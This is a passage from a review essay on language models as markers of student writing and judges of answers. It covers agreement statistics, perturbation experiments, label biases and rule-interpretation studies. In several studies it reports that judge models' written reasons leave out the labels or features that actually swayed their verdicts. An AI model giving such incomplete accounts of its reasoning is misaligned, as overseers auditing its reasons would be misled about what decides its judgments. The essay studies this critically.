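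From this agreement, Christodoulou and Wheadon infer that the AI is broadly "valuing the same things" as people. They also report that its scores rise as children get older, quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research would predict. Both findings support their inference, but neither rules out that the AI is relying on a proxy for quality. Children also write more as they get older, so a program that counted words would probably show them improving too. Christodoulou and Wheadon themselves use a judge that measures only length as an example of one that is reliable but meaningless. They also say that AI still struggles with responses unlike those in its training data, as the imitation hypothesis predicts.

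The company examines the largest disagreements after each assessment and says most come from human judges pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. If so, human error explains some of the gap between 82% and perfect agreement. But the people deciding who was at fault work for the company. An independent reader could check those cases without knowing which verdict came from the AI.

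### Why the stories went better than the essays

A percentage of pairs and a QWK are on different scales. Tossing a coin would match a human judge on half of all pairs, but its expected QWK would be zero. For a fairer comparison, suppose that two judges' marks follow roughly bell-shaped distributions and correlate at r. They will then put a random pair of essays in the same order with probability

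1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

By this rough calculation, the combined models in the psychology study would have agreed with the academics on about 74% of pairs at Cambridge, 66% at Nottingham and 63% at Manchester. The change of scale explains part of the difference, but all three figures are well below 82%.

Models may also judge work better when asked to compare pieces than when asked to mark them. According to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the company first tried having models give marks, and found the results underwhelming, with occasional large errors that it couldn't explain. People do better with comparisons too. *Comparative Judgement*, by the English exam board AQA, cites a review in which the reliability of such assessments ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually achieve with a mark scheme. More consistent human verdicts are also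 easier for a model to agree with.

Asking a model to compare two pieces of writing doesn't always produce reliable judgments. In January 2025, No More Marking had a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose the better of two stories by ten-year-olds. Swapping the order of the stories changed 23% of its decisions. The company concluded at the time that models were easily misled and contradicted themselves.

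How often two judges agree also depends on which pairs they see. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each piece of work a strength θ. The chance that a judge prefers piece i to piece j is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

The better piece wins only 55% of the time if the strengths differ by 0.2, but 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Two competent judges will therefore often disagree on close pairs, while a set of pairs that are far apart will produce high agreement whoever is judging. Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. Those that made more of their mistakes on pairs that were far apart ranked the work much less accurately than those that made more of them on close pairs. Christodoulou and Wheadon don't say how far apart their pairs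 were, but their remark that the big disagreements are mostly human slips suggests that the AI judges made more of their mistakes on close pairs.

The studies also used different kinds of writing. Children of the same age vary greatly in how well they write, which probably makes many pairs easy to judge. Psychology undergraduates probably vary less, because they have already passed several rounds of selection. A psychology marker also has to know whether the student described an experiment correctly and whether it supports the conclusion, while a judge of children's stories seldom needs specialist knowledge. These studies can't separate the effects of age, subject and method of judging, because they differed in all three. Having the same models both mark and compare the same psychology essays would at least isolate the effect of the method.

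### Do models prefer short essays?

Mathew and colleagues' result on length looks like the opposite of OpRaise's. They had six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, mark more than 5,000 essays by school and university students. On the school essays, two human raters reached a QWK of 0.72 with each other, but no model got above 0.30 with either of them. The models gave higher scores than people did to short, undeveloped essays and lower scores to long essays with small mistakes.

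The models were more generous than people to short essays, but this doesn't mean that they scored short essays above long ones, because the human scores in this collection rise steeply with length. Mathew and colleagues also found that the models avoided extreme scores. People give most short essays low scores, so any judge that avoids low scores will seem generous to short essays, even if it ignores length. In the psychology study, too, human marks rose slightly more with length than the models' did. So in both studies the models could have been rewarding length, but less than people did.

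An automatic checker found at least one spelling mistake in every essay with the top human score, and the models often marked these essays down and mentioned the mistakes. The human raters seem to have overlooked errors that didn't stop them following the argument. If accurate spelling matters mainly because it helps the reader, the raters were applying the standard with its purpose in mind, while the models were applying it literally. Mathew and colleagues suggest something similar, but say that the available data can't test it. An examiner might reasonably think that spelling matters for its own sake.

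The models' comments matched their scores, with more praise for higher-scoring essays, but the models may have set the scores before writing the comments, as some human markers do.

### Bioscience essays and similar averages

*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test on 50 first-year bioscience essays from Cardiff University. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked them again under four conditions, some of which included examples of human marks or feedback.

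The human markers gave an average of 66 overall, and the models' averages ranged from about 4 points lower to 7 points higher. The differences on individual essays were much larger. The models' overall marks ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it, and their marks for organisation ranged from 37 below to 40 above. According to the researchers' statistical model, a language model would give about 66 to an essay that human markers gave 50, and about 67 to one they gave 80. It would therefore barely distinguish a weak essay from an excellent one, even though its average would be almost exactly right. Giving the models examples of human marking brought only small and inconsistent improvements.

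The models' average marks were closer to the human ones on the more reflective criteria, such as how students justified their choices, than on content, structure and citations. Kay and colleagues had expected the opposite, because those features seem easier for a program to recognise, and they couldn't explain the result. It may reflect the academics' marking as much as the models', because only one academic marked each essay.

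### Estonian exams and counted features

Estonia is moving its school-leaving exams onto computers, so Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested models on about 1,500 essays from trial exams in years 9 and 12. Two people had scored each essay on nine criteria, for a total of up to 27 points. The best model on the year 9 essays, GPT-4o, gave scores 2.7 points from the average human total. In year 12, GPT-4.1's scores were 5 points off and much too high.

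The researchers also calculated a range for each essay, from the total of the lower of the two human scores on each criterion to the total of the higher scores. They conclude that the models always stayed within this range, but in their results the models did so for only 36% to 68% of essays, depending on the model and the year.

For the five criteria concerned with language, Karjus and colleagues also built a much simpler system. It measured features such as missing punctuation, average word length and the proportion of rare words, and used regression to predict the human scores. This is essentially Page's method from the 1960s with better measurements, and it matched or beat the language models. The comparison favoured the simpler system because it had learned from human scores on these exams and could predict fractions of a point, while the language models could give only whole numbers.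 Even so, it agreed with people about vocabulary as well as the language models did, although nobody would credit it with understanding vocabulary.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 20 year 12 essays and mark them itself. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points and the other one 26, while its marks for students' essays averaged 18. The human markers had given full marks only nine times in the whole year group, and no essay received full marks from both markers. But no person marked GPT-4.1's essays, and its instructions for writing them included a version of the rubric. The essays may have been excellent, or GPT-4.1 may have written the kind of essay it marks highly.

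### Why agreement cannot settle the question

If a model's marks are almost unrelated to those of a consistent panel, the model is neither imitating the panel nor judging by the same standard. But high agreement is compatible with all three hypotheses, as another invented case shows.

Suppose a quarter of the variation in teachers' marks comes from the essays' merit and a quarter from their length. The other half is personal to each teacher, partly carelessness and partly reasonable disagreement, for example about whether an original argument makes up for patchy coverage. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that merit and length are unrelated. The correlation between two teachers' marks is then 0.5.

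| Judge | Correlation with one teacher | Correlation with the average of many teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Measures only merit | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Measures only length | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Imitates what teachers have in common | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The perfect judge of merit agrees with a teacher no better than a word counter does. The imitator agrees with a teacher better than either of them because, like the teachers, it favours longer work. It also agrees with each teacher better than another teacher would, so agreement between two people isn't the "logical limit" that OpRaise takes it to be.

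Kay and colleagues suggest comparing models with a consensus of several human markers rather than one. This would remove much of the variation between individual teachers, so all three correlations would rise. But the teachers' shared preference for length would remain, and the judge of merit would still correlate with their marks only as well as the word counter does.

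## Experiments that change the work or what the judge is told about it

Altering the essays can show whether a judge is responding to merit or to length, which its agreement with teachers can't. An experimenter changes one thing, holds everything else fixed and sees whether the verdict changes. Some alterations, such as breaking a step in an argument, should affect the verdict, while others, such as swapping the order of two answers, should not. A judge needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that gives every essay 4 out of 6 would correctly ignore irrelevant changes but also miss the relevant ones. The experimenter needs to know which way, if any, the mark should move after the change, but doesn't need a correct human mark for each essay.

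These experiments depend on edits that change only the intended quality. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading (2026)* reports that a model graded short answers less accurately after a program had replaced random words with synonyms. But replacing "mass" with "weight" in a physics answer may make it wrong, in which case a lower mark would be correct. *From Structure to Validity (2026)* describes a stricter procedure, in which researchers rewrite an answer to fail a chosen criterion, check the new version against every criterion, and keep it only if the result for the chosen criterion alone has changed.

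Verdicts also change by chance, because many models answer the same request differently on different occasions. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore send each unaltered request twice and calculate an excess:

excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on plain repetition.

Suppose a fake citation alone would change a judge's verdict on 20 of 100 pairs of answers, and chance changes one verdict in ten. Chance will reverse about 2 of those 20 changes and add about 8 among the other 80 pairs, so the experimenter sees about 18 + 8 = 26 changes. Repeating the judgments without the citation would give about 10 changes, so the excess is about 16, which is less than the true effect of 20. Measuring the excess this way can understate the effect of a citation, but it doesn't exaggerate it.

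### Misspelled, embellished and shuffled essays

An early experiment on essays showed how much a scorer's agreement with human marks can differ from its sensitivity to changes in an essay. *Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) compared BERT and two similar programs with LLMs such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first group were earlier and much smaller language models that the researchers trained on thousands of marked essays, while the LLMs mostly worked from instructions alone. Both groups marked essays by learners of English, and then marked altered versions of the same essays.

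The table shows the average change in mark, on a scale from 1 to 5, for 1,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam. The LLMs in the table had no marked examples to work from.

| Change to the essay | BERT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the errors | +1.03 | +0.64 | +0.92 |
| Misspell many words | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Use rarer words and more complex sentences | +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.66 |
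| Use simpler words and sentences | −0.69 | +0.01 | −0.24 |
| Shuffle the sentences within each paragraph | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| Shuffle the sentences across the whole essay | −0.01 | −0.42 | −0.29 |
| **Agreement with human marks (QWK)** | **0.74** | **0.41** | **0.38** |

BERT's marks agreed with the human markers' far better than either LLM's did, but they hardly changed when the sentences were shuffled. BERT had probably never needed to learn about order, because the student essays it was trained on were already in a more or less sensible order. Selecting a scorer by its agreement with people would therefore have favored the one that barely distinguished a coherent argument from the same sentences shuffled.

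The LLMs did better, but the relative sizes of their deductions look odd. GPT-4 deducted almost three times as much for misspelled words as for shuffling the whole essay, although readers can usually follow a misspelled argument and would struggle with a shuffled one. The difference is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues compared the score changes with the direction that exam rubrics imply, not with human marks for the altered essays. Many learners' essays are also loosely organised already, so shuffling may harm them less than it would a good essay.

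Some of the expected changes are debatable too. In a second collection, of essays by school pupils, one student writes about wanting to save money and open a shoe shop. The embellished version begins "my ambition is to accumulate sufficient capital and diligently strive to generate income". Llama 3 70B marked such rewrites in this collection an average of 1.63 points higher than the originals. Wang and colleagues count a rise as correct because the rubrics they studied reward a broad vocabulary and varied sentences. This is defensible in an exam that tests command of English, but a teacher who values vocabulary because it makes the meaning precise would probably prefer the plain version with its spelling corrected. The experiment therefore tests whether a model follows the rubric, which it could do without understanding what the rubric is for.

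The researchers also asked GPT-4 to comment on the original and altered versions of some of the pupils' essays. Three people read each pair of comments, without seeing the essays, and tried to detect the alteration. They detected it for every embellished essay and 68% of the misspelled ones, but only 20% of those with all their sentences shuffled. GPT-4 gave the shuffled essays lower marks, but a student reading its comments would seldom have learned why. One reason is that GPT-4 had already recommended better organisation for many of the originals.

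### Weakening famous prose

Literary prose allows subtler changes than school essays do. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took a passage from each of five novels: *Beloved*, *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, *Mrs Dalloway*, *The Great Gatsby* and *1984*. Moëll rewrote each passage by hand in six ways. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, then scored every version out of 10. Moëll repeated the experiment five times.

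| Change to the passage | Average loss, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Replace unusual words with common ones | 0.41 |
| Remove images and sensory detail | 0.56 |
| Make the sentences short and uniform | 1.99 |
| Make the voice generic and neutral | 2.34 |
| Simplify and break up the sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

The model often praised "precise vocabulary" in its reasoning about good writing. Yet changing "spiteful" to "mean" and "venom" to "anger" in the opening of *Beloved*, and making similar changes elsewhere, lowered the passages' scores less than any other kind of edit. Moëll sees a gap between the reasons the model states and the features that affect its score. On Hills's account of understanding, someone who gives a reason for a verdict should reconsider the verdict when that reason no longer holds, so we would expect a larger drop.

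The gap may be smaller than it looks in the table, because the edits weren't the same size. Swapping a few words for near-synonyms changes a passage much less than recasting its sentences, so a loss seven times larger doesn't mean that the model gives structure seven times as much weight. A critic could also sincerely admire the word "venom" and still think that replacing it with "anger" does the passage little harm. The edits for rhythm and structure also overlap, since both break long sentences into short ones.

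Making the voice generic lowered the score of Woolf's passage by 5.7 points and Orwell's by only 0.4. Unlike Page's regression, DeepSeek R1 seems to give the same feature different weight in different passages, although Moëll may simply have had more voice to remove from Woolf's.

The fame of some texts makes all these results harder to interpret. In a related experiment with 30 texts, the model named the author or the work in its reasoning for four of the five literary passages, including those by Morrison, García Márquez and Woolf. A model that recognises *Beloved* may keep its score high because of the novel's reputation, which would hide some of the damage done by plainer words. But reputation can't fully explain the scores, because the same passages lost more than five points on average when Moëll applied all the changes. Moëll's imitations of famous authors scored 7.8 on average, against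 9.3 for the originals, but the imitations were probably worse, so the gap may not be due to fame.

The experiment also covers only five passages, one researcher made all the edits, and no human readers scored the passages. Scores from a second model, QwQ-32B, also fell least with plainer vocabulary (0.40 points) and much more with weaker structure and voice, but Moëll ran that comparison only once. A single run can be misleading, because in the first run with DeepSeek R1, simpler vocabulary appeared not to lower scores at all.

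### Answers written to pass and to fail

A more direct test gives the judge a criterion and two answers, one written to meet it and the other to fail it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) used health conversations for which clinicians had written marking criteria. For each conversation, the researchers picked one criterion and had a small model, Mistral-7B, write both answers. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each answer separately. A competent judge should pass the answer written to meet the criterion and fail the other.

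The judge passed the answer written to pass and failed the one written to fail in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It passed both answers in 21.7% of pairs, failed both in 22.7%, and got both wrong in the remaining 17.8%. The judge did not do much better than tossing a coin for each answer, which would get about 25% of pairs right.

Flaws in the answers may explain part of the result. Meeting a clinician's criterion can take medical knowledge that Mistral-7B lacks, and if neither answer met it, the judge was right to fail both. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand to guard against this. Chance may also have lowered the figure. The study lists a sampling temperature of 1 for its models, at which the same request can produce different verdicts. It reports no repeated requests, so an excess can't be calculated.

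Bagaria and colleagues then reversed the criterion without changing the answers. The judge reversed its verdict for 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another. These figures are weaker evidence than the first, though they look worse, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. An answer that doesn't mention a drug, for example, fails both "advises the patient to stop taking the drug" and "advises the patient to keep taking the drug". The judge failed 82% of the first model's answers under both versions.

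They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the wording of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails, was between 80% and 88%, where guessing would give 50%. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion, because few answers meet a demanding one. So the pairs of answers are a better test, and they suggest that this judge often failed to apply the criterion it was given. Bagaria and colleagues say model capacity isn't the problem, but they tested only one judge, which had 7 billion parameters and was very small for 2026.

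### Labels for dates and authors

Experimenters can avoid changing more of an answer than they intended by leaving its text alone and changing only a label beside it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason, using 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair, they added a made-up statement about each text, for example that one story dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. They then swapped the statements and asked again.

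They measured how much the swap changed the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first text. If a judge chose the first story 60 times out of 100 when it had the recent date and 44 times out of 100 when it had the old one, the shift towards recent stories would be 16 points. The table gives the shifts for stories and, in brackets, the share of written reasons that mentioned the label.

| Judge | Recent over old | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author |
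|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

The judges also tended to favour authors labelled old over those labelled young, though none of the reasons they gave for choosing a story mentioned age. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction.

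A label can be legitimate evidence, since a reader who can't check an explanation of vaccines has some reason to prefer one from 2025 to one from 1950, or one by an expert. On the factual explanations, GPT-4o shifted by 18 points towards texts labelled as an expert's over those labelled as from an unknown source, and by 30 points towards texts labelled as recent. Choosing a story because of its date or its author's schooling is much harder to defend, because the judge can read the whole story. Yet the average shift across all the labels was larger for stories, at about 23 points, than for explanations, at about 18. The judges may have relied on labels more where merit was harder to establish, as people often do.

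When swapping two labels reverses a judge's choice, a reason that mentions only plot and style leaves out what decided it. The omission isn't necessarily dishonest, since a brief reason can't include everything. But someone auditing these judges by reading their reasons would have found almost no mention of the date, even for Claude 3 Haiku, whose choices of story shifted by 71 points. Human markers' stated reasons can mislead in the same way.

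Counting mentions is an imperfect way to measure candour, though. On the factual explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. A judge can also mention a label in order to reject it. In one example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes that most people supposedly prefer the other answer but that popularity is no measure of accuracy, and it keeps its verdict. Only swapping the label can show whether it influenced the judge, because the judge's reasons can mention a label that had no effect or leave out one that did.

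### Labels on nearly equal summaries

Swapping labels can also show that a judge responds to labels without preferring what they describe. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had one language model summarise each of 1,000 documents twice. The two summaries were usually about equally good. When two people compared 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. Five small open models then judged the pairs.

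When asked directly for a verdict on unlabelled summaries, the judges never declared a tie and split their choices roughly evenly between the two. The researchers then labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. Three of the five judges chose the summary with the language-model label all 1,000 times, and the other two chose it 860 and 750 times.

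When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, the judges still chose the same summary between 750 and 1,000 times, although it now carried the label for older software. A preference for language models would have reversed their choices. The presence of labels seems to have mattered more than their wording, and the experiment doesn't show why. Labels had little effect when the two summaries were identical, and the judges declared a tie at least 97% of the time.

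An automatic comparison of wording suggested that Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B often adapted their explanations to the label even when their verdicts stayed the same, while the other three models rarely did. Tapwal and colleagues also gave the judges false labels, recorded their verdicts and then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries hadn't changed.

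The verdicts changed a lot when the judge had to write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. With the true labels showing, the judges declared 825 to 925 ties in 1,000 pairs, and revealing the true labels after false ones changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts. When the judges were only told to consider the same four criteria, they still favoured the summary labelled as a language model's in 660 to 920 cases.

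The procedure makes a judge draw its conclusion from its reasons, as Hills requires, but it may also just make the judge cautious. A tie is the right verdict for most of these pairs, so they can't show whether a judge that declares so many ties would still recognise a slightly better summary.

### Judges from 2024 and 2026

Most of the judges in these studies were small or old by late 2026. Lukassen and colleagues gave the same altered pairs to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Some pairs were a preferred and a rejected answer to a real request. Others were two correct solutions to a maths or science question, one clearer than the other. The researchers told the judges to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

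The table shows the excess, which is how many more verdicts per 100 changed than when the same judgment was simply repeated. In the last row, the verdict should have changed, so the figure is for verdicts that did not, again allowing for chance.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| State that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
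| Name a strong model as author of the worse answer and a weak one as author of the better | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| State an assistant's identity, such as "female" or "refugee" | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
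| Rewrite an answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Break the better answer's reasoning (failures to react) | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 |

Newer judges are clearly better at ignoring some irrelevant information. The order of the answers, which swayed both older judges, now has little effect. Claims about what most people think also have little effect. The researchers didn't test labels for dates or education, so we don't know whether the large shifts that Marioriyad and colleagues found persist in current models.

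Under the surface hypothesis, padding should raise a mark. GPT-3.5 Turbo did reward it, but the 2026 judges penalized it, so padding affected their verdicts mainly when it was on the better answer. They also reacted to broken reasoning in 89% to 97% of cases, even though the final answer was still correct. A judge that looked only at length, or only at the final answer, could not have done this, so the crudest version of the surface hypothesis is wrong about these models.

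However, the broken reasoning was very easy to spot. In one example, the altered solution to a question about the price of a pen relies on "quantum shopping" and divides by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. The 2024 version of GPT-4o already caught 97% of such cases. Catching them is weak evidence that a judge would notice one wrong step in an otherwise plausible solution.

Invented citations and emotional tone still change many verdicts, and newer models are no better at resisting them. Some of these changes may be justified. Lukassen and colleagues point out that some of the citations were implausible, and a judge should distrust an answer that appears to make up its sources. The instructions also asked the judges to consider how helpful each answer was, and a pupil might well find a maths solution less helpful after an angry rewrite that begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell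 it out for you?" The rewrites may also have made answers less clear. Nearly every judge changed its verdict on some pairs and almost none did on others, so a few rewrites may have damaged the answer itself. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgments of the same pairs could settle this.

These experiments can't separate imitation from a grasp of purpose, because experienced markers also object to padding, nonsense and missing structure.

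### Labels that sway people too

The imitation hypothesis also predicts that models will share some human weaknesses, and to some extent they do. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people and 13 models the same literary passages and labels.

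The passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin chose 30 of the styles, such as a sonnet and a dream, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. The judges saw Queneau's version, in English translation, beside GPT-4's and decided which fitted the style better. Some judges saw the texts without labels, some saw each text labelled with its true author, and others saw the labels swapped.

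People chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when they knew who had written it and 61.5% of the time when it was labelled as human-written, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. For the models, the figures were 29.8% and 64.1%, a difference of 34.3 points. Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain this, because the models showed much the same bias when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they compared "an award-winning AI" with "a human".

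Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a prejudice against machine writing from human text and from the human preferences used in training. That would explain the direction of the effect but not its size, because models that copied people's prejudice should be about as prejudiced as people, and these responded two and a half times as strongly to the label. The models may have learned what people say about machine writing, which could be harsher than how people judge it when they read it. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

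Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version almost exactly half the time (49.4%). Leaving the author's name out of the instructions would therefore remove this source of bias, except when the model recognises the author from the prose, as DeepSeek R1 did with Toni Morrison.

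## Tests of whether models apply a standard by its purpose

A better way to tell imitation from an understanding of purpose is with cases where a standard's wording and purpose lead to different verdicts. Such cases are common in experimental jurisprudence, which studies legal concepts through experiments, often on people with no legal training.

### Brand-new shoes and dirty feet

Suppose the owner of an apartment bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. Four visitors arrive.

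| | Floor stays clean | Floor gets dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **Visitor wears shoes** | Brand-new shoes | Dirty boots |
| **Visitor is barefoot** | Clean feet | Very dirty feet |

Suppose a rule bans shoes to keep a floor clean. Everyone can agree that dirty boots break the rule and clean bare feet don't. Someone who goes only by the wording will say that new shoes break it and dirty feet don't, while someone who goes only by the purpose will say the opposite.

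Most people give some weight to both the wording and the purpose of the rule. Suppose someone rates from 1 to 7 how much they agree that each visitor broke the rule, and gives the boots 7, the new shoes 5, the dirty feet 3 and the clean feet 1. The effect of the wording is the average for the two visitors in shoes minus the average for the two without, which is 6 − 2 = 4. The effect of the purpose is the average for the two who dirty the floor minus the average for the two who don't, which is 5 − 3 = 2.

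Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave cases like these to 115 people and to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. The cases covered four rules, about shoes indoors, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. An earlier study had put its cases online, so they could have been in the models' training data. The researchers therefore wrote a matching set that wasn't online until after the training data ended. In the restaurant cases, the original set has a blind man with a guide dog and another customer with a naughty monkey, while the new set has a service dog and a squawking parrot.

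On the original cases, breaking the wording raised people's ratings by 3.1 points and the models' by 3.1 to 4.2. Defeating the purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.6 points. On the new cases, the effect of breaking the wording fell to 2.8 points for people and fell for every model, to between 2.6 and 3.5, while the effect of defeating the purpose on the models grew to between 2.4 and 3.2. Nunes and colleagues had predicted no such difference between the two sets. They argue that the models responded to something subtle in the new cases that also affected people, and could not have copied this response from published results.

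These results are strong evidence against the surface hypothesis, because a judge that only looked for the word "dog" would have ignored the parrot's noise. They are weaker evidence against imitation. A parrot in a restaurant is very like a monkey in a restaurant, and philosophers of law have argued about vehicles in the park since the 1950s, so a model could have learned how people usually respond to such puzzles without having seen these particular cases. The cases also stated each rule's purpose, which a marker often has to work out.

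A follow-up tested four newer and mostly smaller models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The researchers varied the instructions and sometimes reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. Wording and purpose still affected every model's ratings, and wording had the larger effect. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91 and never below 0.77.

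### Telling a model to hurry

Nunes and colleagues also tested a case where a competent model should differ from people. In the earlier study, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose than people who had to wait 15 seconds. The researchers reminded models of these time limits. A model that answers with a single digit does the same amount of computation whatever the reminder says. A model that understood the rule should therefore ignore the reminder, while one that had memorised the human results should reproduce the difference between the two groups.

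Being told to hurry or wait did not change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Claude 3 Opus classified cases like the new shoes as violations 89% of the time when told to hurry and 98% when told to wait, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from 54% to 70%. People shifted in the same direction. For cases like the dirty feet, Claude's rate also rose, from 18% to 24%, but people's fell. Among the newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3, unlike people, gave purpose more weight when told to wait.

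The human-like shifts may come from memorised results. They may also come from role-play, since some of the instructions told the models to act as participants in a study, and a model playing a hurried participant well would answer as a hurried person does. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini differed from each other far more than either changed with the reminder. Claude almost always went by the wording, while Gemini gave wording and purpose nearly equal weight, and neither is obviously the wrong way to read a rule.

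In the last experiment, five models available in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged the original cases with low, medium or high reasoning effort. Both wording and purpose affected the verdicts of all five. More reasoning made little difference to most of them, though it reduced the effect of the wording on Claude Sonnet 5 from 79 to 69 percentage points. In a small sample of written reasoning that the researchers read, the models mostly argued from the wording and seldom mentioned the purpose, even in cases where only the purpose had been defeated. The written reasoning therefore tended to omit something that affected the verdicts, as also happened with the labels for dates and authors.

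### The letter of the law

Models can be much more literal than people when the task looks more like a judge's work. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A driver had injured his passenger, and the judge had to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applied. Kansas caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others it sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard favouring the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. For the South Dakota versions, the experiment counted the law of the state where both people lived as the correct answer.

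GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the correct state every time. The human judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the party the case made more sympathetic.

Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure from formal law as a mistake. A standard gives a judge discretion, and some legal scholars think judges should sometimes depart from formal law to do justice. If they are right, a judge that never does so could be dangerous. The experiment can't show whether GPT-5 understood the purpose of either doctrine, because a doctrine's wording and purpose didn't conflict in any version. It does show that agreeing with experts can be very different from applying the stated standard.

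### Broad and narrow readings

Many rubrics contain phrases such as "appropriate evidence", and the judge has to decide what they cover. He, Nadeem and colleagues studied the same problem in rules for AI behaviour in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They adapted 56 principles that Anthropic had written for its Claude models, such as "minimize existential risks for humanity". They then asked five open models (two Qwen models, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3 70B) whether real chatbot answers complied with each principle.

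Each of the five judges gave one verdict without guidance, one after being told to read the rule narrowly, and one after being told to read it broadly. When the two readings led to opposite verdicts, the unguided verdict showed which reading the judge used by default. All five leaned towards broad readings on average, but not for every rule. For example, most read a ban on offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly.

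He and colleagues treat broad reading as the counterpart of purposivism, the legal theory that judges should interpret a law by its purpose. But a rule's purpose can also call for a narrower reading. The purpose of the shoe rule extends it to a visitor with dirty feet but exempts one in new shoes. A model that read every rule broadly might fault both visitors, so a tendency to read rules broadly is weak evidence of attention to purpose.

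The judges also disagreed a lot. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of judges who give each verdict. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 when five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, giving all the judges the same method of interpretation usually reduced the entropy, although for some rules only a few of the twelve methods helped. A department that uses several models to mark essays could face the same problem if its rubric doesn't say how to read its terms.

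### When the question changes the answer

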